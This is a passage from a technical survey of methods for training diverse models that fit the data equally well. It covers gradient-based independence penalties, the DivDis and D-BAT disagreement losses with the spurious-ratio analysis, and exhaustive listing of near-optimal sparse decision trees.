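In the 2019 experiments on real data, Ross and colleagues evaluated the models as an *ensemble*, a group whose predictions are combined. They measured AUC, the probability that the ensemble ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They split each of five standard data sets both at random and by distance from the origin. For the distance split, they trained on the nearer half of the points and used the farther half for validation and testing. The table compares local independence training with random restarts, where the networks differ only in their starting weights.

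| Data set | Random split: restarts | Random split: local independence | Distance split: restarts | Distance split: local independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Under the distance split, local independence training made clear gains on two of the five data sets, Mushroom and Ionosphere. The best results from other methods that encourage diversity were 0.94 on Mushroom and 0.90 on Ionosphere, between those of random restarts and local independence training. The researchers chose λ and the number of models using validation points from the farther half, so the results depend on having some labeled data from the new conditions.

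Ross and colleagues also used intensive-care patients' laboratory results, vital signs and demographics to predict deaths in hospital. With 1,000 training cases, local independence training reached an AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.684 for random restarts and 0.697 for negative correlation learning. With the full set of more than a million cases, local independence training and random restarts both reached 0.750, and the smallest λ tested was selected in validation. They suggest that small or selectively collected data sets leave more room for different models.

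A tie in AUC may still be useful to someone looking for alternative explanations. On the full data, local independence training and random restarts gave ensembles with the same AUC, but the average squared cosine between models was 0.3 with local independence training and 0.9 with random restarts. Local independence training therefore made the models rely on the inputs in more varied ways without lowering the ensemble's AUC. Equal ensemble AUC does not show that each model's accuracy would be within a set tolerance, however. In the experiments with 1,000 cases and two models, individual accuracy fell gradually as λ rose.

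The most useful result for interpretation involved blood urea nitrogen and creatinine, which both rise when the kidneys fail. Ordinary networks associated high urea with death, as expected, but associated high creatinine with a somewhat lower risk, which confused the two intensive-care clinicians who discussed the models with the researchers. Correlated measurements can produce this pattern. If two standardized measurements always move together, weights of 1.2 and −0.2 give the same predictions as 0.5 and 0.5. In a pair of networks trained for local independence, one recovered the expected positive association between creatinine and death, and the two largely divided the other main features between them. Comparing the networks showed that the measurements were partly interchangeable. The clinicians had not marked any features beforehand, but their knowledge was needed to recognize the negative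 association as odd. A discussion with two people is also weak evidence that such models are easier to interpret.

### Simplicity bias

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) arrived at a similar penalty while working on a different problem. They learned of the earlier work only after writing their paper. They wanted to counter *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest predictive features and ignore complex ones that predict just as well. They consider a feature simpler if the decision boundary that makes the best use of it needs fewer straight pieces. If a confound is simpler than the feature that matters, ordinary training will favor the confound. Since ordinary training gives the simplest solution, any model that differs from it has to be more complex.

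Teney and colleagues trained networks on *collages*, images made of four tiles. Each tile shows one of two classes from a different dataset: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or photographs of vehicles (CIFAR-10). In training, all four tiles indicate the label. Each of the four test sets keeps one tile informative and randomizes the others. The researchers trained 32 ordinary networks from different random starts, and all of them used only the handwritten digit. This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which ordinary networks blended the available rules. The likely reason for the difference is that the two features in those experiments were equally easy to learn.

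Their method trains many small classifiers in parallel, with an optional shared network that extracts features from the image. The penalty uses the plain dot product of two classifiers' gradients instead of the squared cosine, and each gradient is of the score for the top predicted class. They explain its effect with the same linear approximation as before. The labels fix what every classifier predicts at the training points, but different slopes make the predictions diverge as inputs move away from those points.

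With 96 classifiers, the best one for each test set scored 95.8% on handwritten digits, 84.7% on house numbers, 71.7% on clothing and 61.7% on vehicles. Ordinary networks scored about 50% on the last three. The researchers had first tried training the models one after another, but this failed on the collages because each new model just used another pixel of the same digit.

The collages do not yield equally accurate explanations in the sense used here because, although each of the four tiles predicts the label perfectly, this small network could not classify all of them equally well. It scored 99.7% when only the digit tile was informative during training, but 68.7% when only the vehicle tile was. A classifier that uses only the vehicles would presumably score about 30 percentage points below the best model on ordinary collages, which is far outside any sensible tolerance.

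Gains on more realistic images were small. In one benchmark, networks learn to recognize activities such as climbing from photographs taken in one setting and are tested on photographs from another, for example ice instead of rock. The best of 64 models improved from 64.9% to 67.1%. But a penalty that shrinks every model's gradients reached 67.0%, so the gain may have little to do with diversity. The dot product, unlike the cosine, also falls when gradients shrink. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the best of 64 models improved from 82.9% to 84.2% on average over the four styles. The evidence for diversity was clearer when the researchers used the best PACS model to detect horses and people in another collection. The AUC rose from 74.6% to 79.7%, and shrinking the gradients brought no such gain.

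All these figures come from choosing the best model by its test results. Teney and colleagues defend this as a measure of what a perfect selection method could achieve, and state that the training data cannot identify the right model. For the activity photographs, they also set the penalty weight using test data because they found no reliable alternative. Their experiments support the claim that the penalty can produce a better model, but recognizing that model requires evidence beyond the training data.

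The 2021 paper attributed simplicity bias to training by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead traces it to the network's architecture, especially ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative values with zero. The researchers learned new activation functions for more than 20 data sets. These helped little in standard image classification but improved results on regression and tables of data. Where several image features predicted the label, different learned functions led networks to rely on different features, so changing the architecture could be another way to produce candidates, instead of penalizing similarity. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that the role of the bias differs even among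 types of image task, so always preferring the more complex candidate is no safer than always preferring the simpler one.

### Keeping the gradients on realistic images

The 2021 method needed dozens of models, partly because many of them differed only in which pixels they used. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, returned to the squared cosine and added a second penalty against gradients that point away from the data manifold:

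‖ proj(∇f(x)) − ∇f(x) ‖²

Here proj is the projection onto an estimate of the manifold. In the example with the constant feature x₃, the projection removes the third entry, so each of the two disguised copies of rule C incurs a penalty of (√2)² = 2. Forcing the gradients onto the manifold outright, as the 2019 paper had proposed, worked for linear classifiers but made multilayer networks too difficult to train in their early experiments. After joint training, they switch off both penalties and fine-tune each model on images that keep only the pixels to which that model is more sensitive than any other model is.

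They tested several methods on the collages. The table gives the average over the four test sets, again using the best model for each.

| Training method | Models | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8 | 62.5% |
| Squared cosine | 8 | 63.0% |
| Squared cosine | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Dot product | 8 | 64.2% |
| Dot product | 128 | 79.2% |
| Squared cosine and manifold penalty | 8 | 76.2% |
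| Same, with fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8% |
| Training on data from each test condition | – | 85.5% |

With eight models, the original penalty did hardly better than ordinary training because each network relied on one or a few isolated pixels, as images of the gradients showed. With the manifold penalty, whole tiles emerged as features, although the networks had no built-in information about which pixels are neighbors. The results also depend on details of the setup. With eight models, the dot-product penalty averaged 73.7% in 2021 but 64.2% here, with a smaller network and smoother images.

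Teney and colleagues estimated the manifold from unlabeled images in both the training and test sets, including collages whose tiles disagree. This gives the method an advantage over the original penalty, which used no such images, and makes it more similar to methods that train models to disagree on unlabeled data.

They also tested the method on Camelyon17, a benchmark in which a model has to detect tumors in tissue images from hospitals absent from the training data. Using fixed features from an existing network, they trained 12 linear classifiers at a time. The best one's accuracy on the test hospitals rose from 68.4% with ordinary training to 74.6% with the independence penalty, and to 81.6% with both the penalty and projection onto the manifold. When they repeated the experiment with features from ten existing networks, the full method's gain ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 percentage points.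 The method can find better classifiers only if the fixed features contain the necessary information.

In a test with yes/no questions about photographs, three models trained this way scored 68.7% at best, compared with 67.9% for ordinary training. On questions with unusual answers, they reached 72.5%, compared with 66.5%. Their predictions also depended on more varied image regions. With all question types, the regions still varied, but the gain on unusual answers disappeared.

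### Later tests of the idea

Researchers have also used similar penalties to defend models against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. An attacker usually changes an input along the gradient, so if the gradients of several models point in different directions, one change is less likely to fool them all. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reviews this work, including a finding that the defense also requires gradients that change slowly as the input changes. The same concern applies to explanations, because two networks can have perpendicular gradients at every training point and still respond to the same features a short distance away.

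*Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (2023) replaces the pairwise penalty with a statistical method that uses a group of networks to represent uncertainty about a network's weights. The method pushes the networks apart based on their input gradients, so their differences become part of the uncertainty estimate.

More recent evidence raises doubts about perpendicularity as a measure of difference. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, imposed a related constraint during training, though not on input gradients. In a simple setting, it made networks from later rounds extract information that earlier ones had missed. A harder image test fitted linear classifiers to the networks' internal features and applied them under changed conditions. There, the constrained ensembles did not appear to improve on ensembles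 trained from random starts. Penalizing networks for treating the same examples as similar worked substantially better on that test, but no version of that penalty beat random ensembles in language modeling. Yunis did not test the input-gradient penalty, so these results are stronger evidence against the general idea than against local independence training.

### Costs and choices

The penalty contains input gradients, so reducing it requires differentiating those gradients with respect to the weights. These second derivatives increase memory use and made training take about 1.5 times as long as random restarts in the 2019 experiments. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 78 pairs with 13 models to 4,560 with 96. Teney and colleagues limited the computation by training small classifiers on a shared set of features, and ran all their 2021 experiments on one laptop. But the shared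 network has to stay fixed while the independence penalty applies. Otherwise it could copy the same information into several features, and the classifiers could satisfy the penalty by using different copies. For linear classifiers on fixed features, the gradients equal the weights, so the second derivatives are unnecessary.

The angle between two models' gradients also depends on the units of the features. Suppose the gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If an analyst records the second feature in millimeters instead of centimeters, the gradients become (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with a cosine of 0.98, although the models' predictions haven't changed. Ross and colleagues recommend standardizing the features first. This removes the dependence on units, but it is still a choice about which changes count as equally large. They also found that the method worked well with ReLU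 and softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU, but inconsistently with sigmoid and tanh activations.

The number of models is the hardest setting to choose. At most D directions can be perpendicular in D dimensions, and the data usually support far fewer accurate models. A model may still mix a confound with the feature that matters if there are too few models, and several models may each learn only part of a good rule if there are too many. For the collages, Teney and colleagues estimated that the data manifold had about 24 dimensions, and results did get worse with more than 24 models. That estimate is only an upper limit, well above the actual number of rules, which was four.

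When Ross and colleagues trained too many models together, some had low training accuracy while the gradients stayed different, which is a practical sign to stop adding models. The number of models that training can keep apart depends on λ as well as the data. In the intensive-care study with 1,000 cases, two models with λ = 1 and 13 models with λ of about 0.005 gave similar improvements.

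## Training models to disagree on unlabelled data

Comparing gradients shows only indirectly whether two models will answer new cases differently. Training can compare their answers directly if the analyst has unlabelled inputs from the conditions where the model will be used. One part of the loss trains every model to fit the labelled data, and another pushes the models' predictions apart on the unlabelled inputs. DivDis and D-BAT both work this way.

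Unlabelled inputs are often easy to get. A hospital, for example, may have archived scans that nobody has diagnosed. These inputs also narrow the search for different models. Lee and colleagues treat two near-optimal models as equivalent if they predict the same label for every unlabelled input, so with n inputs and two classes, there are at most 2ⁿ groups of models to tell apart.

Either method can therefore separate two candidates only if the unlabelled data contains *disagreement points*, which are inputs on which the candidates predict different labels. If the unlabelled photographs include no cow on sand and no camel on grass, the animal rule and the background rule predict the same label for every photograph, so neither method can separate them.

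### The two loss functions

DivDis trains one network with several *heads*, which are final layers that share all the earlier layers but make separate predictions. Let f_i be head i and ŷ_i its prediction on an unlabelled input. Training minimises

Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷ_i ; ŷ_j) + λ₂ Σ_i KL( p(ŷ_i) ‖ p(y) )

The first part is each head's cross-entropy on the labelled data. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled data:

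I(ŷ_i ; ŷ_j) = Σ_a Σ_b p(a, b) ln [ p(a, b) / ( p_i(a) p_j(b) ) ]

Here p(a, b) is the average probability, over a batch of unlabelled inputs, that head i predicts class a and head j predicts class b. The terms p_i(a) and p_j(b) are the average probabilities of each prediction on its own. Mutual information is zero when knowing one head's prediction doesn't help predict the other's.

The third part keeps a head from predicting the same class for every unlabelled input. Suppose that, in the two-feature example, a head predicts minus only when both features are negative. It makes no training errors, and it predicts plus whenever the features have opposite signs. If the features have opposite signs in all the unlabelled inputs, the head's prediction never varies, so its mutual information with any other head is zero. The third part uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when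 two distributions match, to measure how far each head's overall class frequencies are from an expected distribution p(y). Lee and colleagues suggest using the training labels' frequencies as p(y) if the new conditions should have similar ones. If the expected split is even, the penalty for a head that always predicts plus is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Lee and colleagues call this part optional, but leaving it out lowered accuracy on the worst subgroup from 82.4% to 77.5% on a bird benchmark, and by 5.1 and 6.1 points on two of four tasks with photographs of faces. On the other two face tasks, accuracy changed by less than one point. A head that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 on every unlabelled input has zero mutual information with the other heads and matches p(y) when the classes are equally likely, so the loss does not distinguish an independent rule from uncertainty.

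D-BAT trains a first network in the usual way. It then trains a second one on the labelled data with an added penalty, which sums the following over the unlabelled inputs and multiplies the total by a constant α:

−ln( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) )

Here p₁(0) is the first network's probability for class 0, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks' labels differ when each label is sampled from that network's output probabilities. The penalty is close to 0 when the networks confidently disagree and 0.69 when the second gives both classes equal probability, and it grows without limit as they agree more confidently. With more than two classes, D-BAT keeps the class that one of the networks predicts and merges the others into a single alternative.

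Pagliardini and colleagues justify this with a worst-case argument. Nobody can measure the first network's error in the new conditions without labels. But if the right rule also fits the training data, that error is at most the largest disagreement between the first network and any other model that fits the data. The second network approximates the model that disagrees most.

### Opposite predictions from the same feature

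Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because disagreement alone does not show that two models use different features. A model and its exact opposite disagree on every input but depend on the same features. If one head labels photographs by their background, its opposite also needs only the background.

The two-feature example, where rule A uses x₁, rule B uses x₂ and rule C uses their sum, shows what each loss favours. Suppose the first model has learned rule A. The table compares possible second models on two sets of unlabelled data. The first set is spread evenly over all four quadrants, and the second is spread evenly over only the two quadrants absent from the training data, where x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs.

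| Second model | Disagreement with A, four quadrants | Mutual information, four quadrants | Disagreement with A, two unseen quadrants | Mutual information, two unseen quadrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule B | 50% | 0 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Rule C | 25% | 0.13 | 50% | 0 |
| Opposite of A | 100% | 0.69 | 100% | 0.69 |

Across all four quadrants, each combination of predictions from A and B is equally common, so their mutual information is 0 and DivDis favours B. On the two unseen quadrants alone, A and B always disagree, so each prediction determines the other and their mutual information reaches its maximum of ln 2 (0.69 nats). DivDis then favours rule C, which blends the features.

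D-BAT has the reverse problem. On the unseen quadrants, its penalty for the pair A and B is 0 when both are certain of their predictions. The opposite of A also gets a penalty of 0 there, but it mislabels every training point, so B has the lower total loss. When the unlabelled data cover all four quadrants, B agrees with A half the time. If both models are 99% sure of every prediction, the penalty averages 1.97 per input for B and 0.02 for the opposite of A, so it pulls the second model away from the training labels.

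The labels can rule out the opposite of A only if the network cannot tell the two data sets apart. If all the unlabelled scans come from a different scanner, a flexible network can apply rule A to the training scans and its opposite to the others. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut of this kind. They found that larger networks needed a smaller α to avoid it. Their values ranged from 1 to 0.000001, so there is no obvious default.

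### Joint and sequential training

DivDis trains all its heads together. In a two-feature test by Lee and colleagues, both heads first learned nearly the same rule and diverged only after about 100 training steps. When the researchers trained 20 linear heads, these together covered the whole range of linear rules that fit the labelled points, including the diagonal one. Because the heads share most of the network, a training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one.

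Pagliardini and colleagues also tried joint training but found it unstable. On two-feature data, it produced two rules that were both more complex than necessary, whereas sequential training kept the simplest rule and added a different one. They advise keeping the simplest rule because nobody knows in advance whether it is the confounded one. However, sequential training requires a separate network for each candidate.

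In sequential training, the first network may already have blended the features, which stopped the search in find-another-explanation. D-BAT can get past this point in the linear case. If the first model is rule C and the unlabelled data come from the unseen quadrants, A and B disagree with C more than any other linear rule that fits the labels, so the second model would be one of them and the third would be the other. But a flexible network could disagree with C everywhere in those quadrants by using the sign of whichever feature is smaller in absolute value. That rule also fits all the training labels, and it again uses both features.

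### Results on benchmarks

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three artificial data sets in which a confound predicts every training label. In the first, each handwritten digit has its own colour. In the other two, each image joins a digit to a picture of clothing or a vehicle. The colour or the digit is random in the test images. The researchers also used three existing benchmarks: Waterbirds, the tumour images of Camelyon17, and Office-Home, which shows 65 kinds of object in several styles. They trained two networks per data set and reported the one with the better accuracy on labelled validation data.

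| Data set | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled inputs from the test conditions | D-BAT, unlabelled inputs from other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | – |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

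Two figures in the last column are not comparable with the first column. The coloured-digit test in the last column used only five digits, and ordinary training reached 27.1% on it. On Office-Home, ordinary training matched D-BAT's 51.7%. For the vehicle data, the unlabelled images in the last column showed frogs, cats and other things but no cars or trucks, and most of the gain disappeared.

The gains are largest where the researchers planted a perfect confound. The important exception is Camelyon17, whose confounds come from real differences between hospitals. But the researchers still used labelled images from a hospital outside the training data to choose α and the better network for Camelyon17.

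Lee and colleagues made existing benchmarks harder by removing every training example in which the confound and the label disagreed. Their unlabelled data came from the original validation sets, which still contain such examples. In the CelebA tasks, the label and the confound are both attributes of a face. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the confound is the presence of words such as "never". The table gives accuracy on the worst subgroup. Lee and colleagues used two heads for DivDis and chose between them with a few labels from the new conditions.

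| Data set | Label | Confound | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA | Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA | Attractive | Smile | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA | Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
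| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

Group DRO is a weak baseline here because it works by giving more weight to subgroups that Lee and colleagues had removed. A better comparison on Waterbirds applies the same selection step to two independently trained networks. The selected network scored 36.0%, so most of DivDis's advantage came from its training stage, which produced a better network to select. DivDis clearly failed on the wavy-hair task, where even ordinary training did better.

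A more natural test was detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Many patients in the data had already received a chest drain, and a network can detect the drain instead of the disease. DivDis slightly raised the AUC for patients without a drain, from 0.717 to 0.737, and barely changed it for those with one. Someone had to identify the confound first, because the researchers selected the unlabelled images so that half showed a drain.

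On the collages with four informative tiles, DivDis with four heads scored 99.4% on handwritten digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on vehicles. Its average was close to that of eight separate models trained with the gradient penalty. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the images, models trained with the gradient penalty learned only the digits, even when there were 16 of them, while DivDis lost little accuracy. DivDis compares predictions, so it avoids producing models that differ only in which pixels of the same digit they use. But it used unlabelled collages whose tiles disagreed, and that version of the gradient method did not.

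### The spurious ratio

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, examined how far these results depend on the unlabelled data. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data unlike the training data.) They describe a data set by its *spurious ratio*, the share of inputs on which the confounded rule and the true rule give the same label:

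r = share of inputs x for which h(x) = h*(x)

Here h is the confounded rule and h* is the true one. The ratio is 1 if the confound always predicts the right label, 0.5 if a two-class confound carries no information about the label, and 0 if it always predicts the wrong one. If A is the confounded rule in the two-feature example and B is the true one, the ratio is 1 on the training data, 0.5 on the four quadrants together and 0 on the two unseen quadrants.

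Their Proposition 1 covers this example with linear rules, assuming the first model has learned the confound. To compare only the loss functions, they used DivDis-Seq, a sequential version of DivDis.

- *At a ratio of 0*, D-BAT's second model is the true rule B, while DivDis-Seq finds the blended rule C.
- *At a ratio of 0.5*, DivDis-Seq finds B, while D-BAT finds the opposite of A and mislabels the training data.
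- *In between*, the rule that DivDis-Seq finds turns gradually from C to B. Its distance from B is the angle whose tangent is (1 − 2r)/(1 − r). At a ratio of 0.25, this is about 34 degrees.

The proof assumes that models are completely certain of their predictions, so D-BAT's penalty becomes infinite if they agree on even one unlabelled point. Under that assumption, D-BAT jumps to the opposite of A as soon as the ratio rises above 0. In experiments with 500 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled points, the change was gradual. Small neural networks followed the same pattern as the linear models. At ratios of 0.25 and 0.5, D-BAT's second network misclassified training data, so it would fail any strict accuracy requirement.

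Benoit and colleagues repeated the test on images that join a digit to a car or truck, varying the proportion of unlabelled images that had the confounded combinations. D-BAT again did best at a proportion of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and each method's accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other proportions. Changing the weight of the diversity term did not remove the pattern. As the proportion approached 1, the accuracy of both methods fell to chance, as it must when the unlabelled data repeat the confound in the training data.

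The effect was much smaller on photographs of faces, where hair colour was the label and gender the confound:

| Method | Ratio 0 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| DivDis-Seq | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method's score changed by less than two points between ratios of 0 and 0.5, and the large losses came at a ratio of 1. For data like these, having some unlabelled inputs that break the confound matters far more than getting their share exactly right.

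The ratio also helps explain some of the earlier results. The Waterbirds validation set shows half of each type of bird on each background, so DivDis had unlabelled data with a ratio of 0.5, its best value. In the coloured-digit test with ten random colours, the colour rule would be right for about one image in ten, which is close to D-BAT's best value. D-BAT's other results are harder to reconcile with the theory. The digit-and-clothing test had a ratio of about 0.5, where Proposition 1 predicts failure, but D-BAT reached 94.8%. The proposition correctly describes what the penalty favours, but a real network with a suitable α can still learn a useful rule.

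### Diversity without accuracy

A good spurious ratio is still not enough, because unlabelled inputs allow a huge number of labellings and most of them are useless. Benoit and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 that, for N unlabelled inputs with two classes, there can be 2N − 1 models that all fit the training data, agree with one another on at most half the unlabelled inputs, and score no better than 50% against the true labels.

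The proof borrows a set of binary strings from coding theory, the Hadamard code. For N = 4, let the true labels be 0000. The seven other strings in the code are

0101, 0011, 0110, 1111, 1010, 1100, 1001

Any two of these strings differ in at least two positions, so each pair of models agrees on at most half the inputs. Each string also differs from 0000 in at least two positions, so no model is more than 50% accurate. The same holds for any other set of true labels if we flip the corresponding positions in every string. An analyst could therefore have seven very diverse models for four inputs without having a good one.

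Real networks favour some labellings over others. Benoit and colleagues measured this with an *agreement score*, which is how often two networks trained on the same labelling from different starting weights agree on new inputs. On small photographs with a planted confound, the true labelling scored 0.83, and one with random labels outside the training data scored 0.63. The candidates from D-BAT and DivDis scored 0.82 and 0.81, so they followed patterns that a network learns consistently, but they were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate.

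The patterns a network learns easily depend on its architecture and its *pretraining*, meaning earlier training on other data. Benoit and colleagues compared ten combinations of the two on Office-Home and on a version of Waterbirds with a perfect confound. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. MoCo-v2 pretrains ResNet-50 without labels. The Waterbirds figures in the table are accuracies on the worst subgroup.

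| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds: ordinary | Waterbirds: D-BAT | Waterbirds: DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary | Office-Home: D-BAT | Office-Home: DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-50, labelled images | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
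| ViT-B/16, labelled images | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

For each method on each data set, the second-best combination scored between 10 and 21 points lower than the best. The best network for birds was not the best for household objects. The best network also could not be chosen by its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection used for pretraining, because the most accurate network on ImageNet did poorly in both tests. DivDis's 70.5% is well below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. Benoit and colleagues used a different version of the bird data and switched off *augmentation*, the random altering of training images.

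Training models to disagree helped much more on Waterbirds than on Office-Home. On Waterbirds with the best network, D-BAT and DivDis more than doubled the accuracy of ordinary training. On Office-Home, switching to a better network improved ordinary training by 17.6 points, and D-BAT added only another 3.3. Office-Home has no single planted confound, and a better network may recognise the objects more reliably.

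The best network can even change with the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues showed this on small photographs with two artificial confounds. A simple fully connected network tended to learn one of them, and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, tended to learn the other. They kept the training data fixed and built two unlabelled sets, each with a ratio of 0 for one confound and 0.5 for the other. D-BAT with the simple network scored 89.2% on the set that suited it and 55.4% on the other. With ResNet-18 it scored 77.0% and 56.7%. They designed the data to produce this reversal, so the experiment doesn't show how often it happens.

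### More candidates and other remedies

Training more candidates did not make up for the lack of a good one in this study. Benoit and colleagues took the second-best network for each method and data set and raised the number of candidates from two to five. DivDis on Waterbirds scored 49.4%, 51.7%, 49.6% and 48.4% as the number rose, and the other results varied just as little. With 64 heads, DivDis became worse. The researchers suspect that averaging over all pairs of heads weakens the loss, and suggest penalising the most similar pair instead.

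Two candidates are not always enough. On the collages, which contain four separate rules, going from two heads to four raised DivDis's accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%. The bird data have only one planted confound, so there is no other planted rule for a third candidate to learn.

Benoit and colleagues suggest combining the two diversity losses according to an estimate of the spurious ratio, or collecting unlabelled data with a chosen ratio. Both require information that unlabelled data do not contain. If the first network has learned the confound, its accuracy in the new conditions equals the ratio, so one could estimate a ratio of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05 by labelling 100 random inputs. But this assumes that the first network is the confounded one. Benoit and colleagues also propose giving each candidate a different architecture or pretraining, which would at least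 prevent all the candidates from depending on one network's biases. They tested none of their proposals.

Training also requires choosing weights for the diversity terms. Lee and colleagues found that settings with high accuracy on held-out training data also did well on the worst subgroup in the new conditions, so choosing the weights this way would require no extra labels. Their evidence comes from the ordinary versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. The Waterbirds training data still include some birds on the unusual background, whereas a data set with a perfect confound would have no such examples to guide the choice.

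Even when there is not enough evidence to choose one of D-BAT's networks, averaging their predictions can help flag unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained four networks with D-BAT on five classes of photographs, then showed them images from other classes. Most of the averaged probabilities were below 0.7, whereas many of those from four ordinary networks were above 0.9. Accuracy on the five known classes was almost the same, at 91.2% and 92%.

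Some users have no unlabelled data from new conditions. Pagliardini and colleagues tried altering training inputs until the two models agreed as little as possible, then using the altered inputs in place of unlabelled data. This worked in two dimensions but failed for deep networks on images, where a tiny change can almost always produce disagreement. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that builds on D-BAT's loss and needs no separate unlabelled set, although the choice of inputs on which models must disagree would still shape the candidates.

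## Searching among all near-optimal models

Training a few alternative models shows that alternatives exist, but not how many others the training missed. For some simple kinds of model, a computer can list every near-optimal model, meaning every one within the tolerance of the best. Neural networks have too many near-optimal versions to list, so researchers search for a varied selection of them.

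### Listing every sparse decision tree

A decision tree asks yes/no questions about an input, and each sequence of answers ends in a *leaf*, which gives the prediction. A tree is *sparse* if it has few leaves. Exact searches usually minimise an objective that charges for both mistakes and size:

objective = share of wrong predictions + λ × number of leaves

The near-optimal set then contains every tree whose objective is within the tolerance of the best one.

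A small example shows how a search can find all the near-optimal models. Suppose there are 100 photographs of cows and camels, and the only features are whether the ground is grass or sand and whether a hump is visible.

| Photographs | Cows | Camels |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, no hump | 48 | 0 |
| Sand, hump | 0 | 45 |
| Grass, hump | 1 | 3 |
| Sand, no hump | 1 | 2 |

Let λ be 0.01, so that each leaf adds as much to the objective as one mistake. A tree that uses only the hump question makes 3 mistakes and has 2 leaves, so its objective is 5%. A tree that uses only the grass question makes 4 mistakes, and its objective is 6%. Nine trees can be built from the two questions, and the lowest objective among them is 5%. With a tolerance of 0.01, seven of the nine are near-optimal.

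The search can establish this without building every tree. Suppose the first question is about grass, and the tree predicts "cow" for all photographs with grass. That leaf adds 4% to the total, 1% for each of its three mistakes and 1% for the leaf itself. Among the photographs on sand, one cow has the same features as two camels, so every tree gets at least one of those three wrong. With at least one leaf on that side, the total cannot fall below 6%. Another question on the sand side would add a leaf and raise the minimum to 7%, which is over the limit, so the search can discard all trees with such a question. This is called *pruning*. The search also saves work by storing results for groups of examples. The photographs with grass and a hump form the same group whichever question comes first, so the search needs to analyse them only once.

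Pruning is essential because the number of possible trees grows so fast with the number of features. There are about 56 trillion trees with 10 yes/no features and at most four questions in a row, and about 150,000 times as many with 20 features.

*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, an algorithm guaranteed to list every near-optimal sparse decision tree. In the paper's tests, TreeFARMS found many more distinct near-optimal trees than any of four sampling methods on every data set, and it found more per second. The sampling methods returned many duplicates, and most of their trees were not near-optimal. One method ran GOSDT, which finds the single best tree, on random subsamples of the data. Many subsamples produced the same tree, and others produced trees that did poorly on the full data.

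If every tree in a complete list of near-optimal trees uses a certain feature, then no accurate sparse tree can do without it. A sample can't establish this because it might have missed an exception. The complete list also gives the exact range of each feature's importance across the set. Users can search it for a tree that meets a further requirement, such as fairness or avoiding certain features, without retraining.

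But the list contains fewer different explanations than trees. The seven trees in the example express only three rules for identifying a cow: one requires grass, one requires no hump, and one requires both. Four trees express the last rule, because the questions can come in either order and some trees include a question whose answer doesn't affect the result. *REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) encounters this redundancy when it uses near-optimal trees as a committee whose disagreements determine which examples to label next. Such committees usually get their variety from random resampling. *REALITrees* uses the full list instead, and weights the trees with a probability distribution called a Gibbs posterior to deal with the redundancy.

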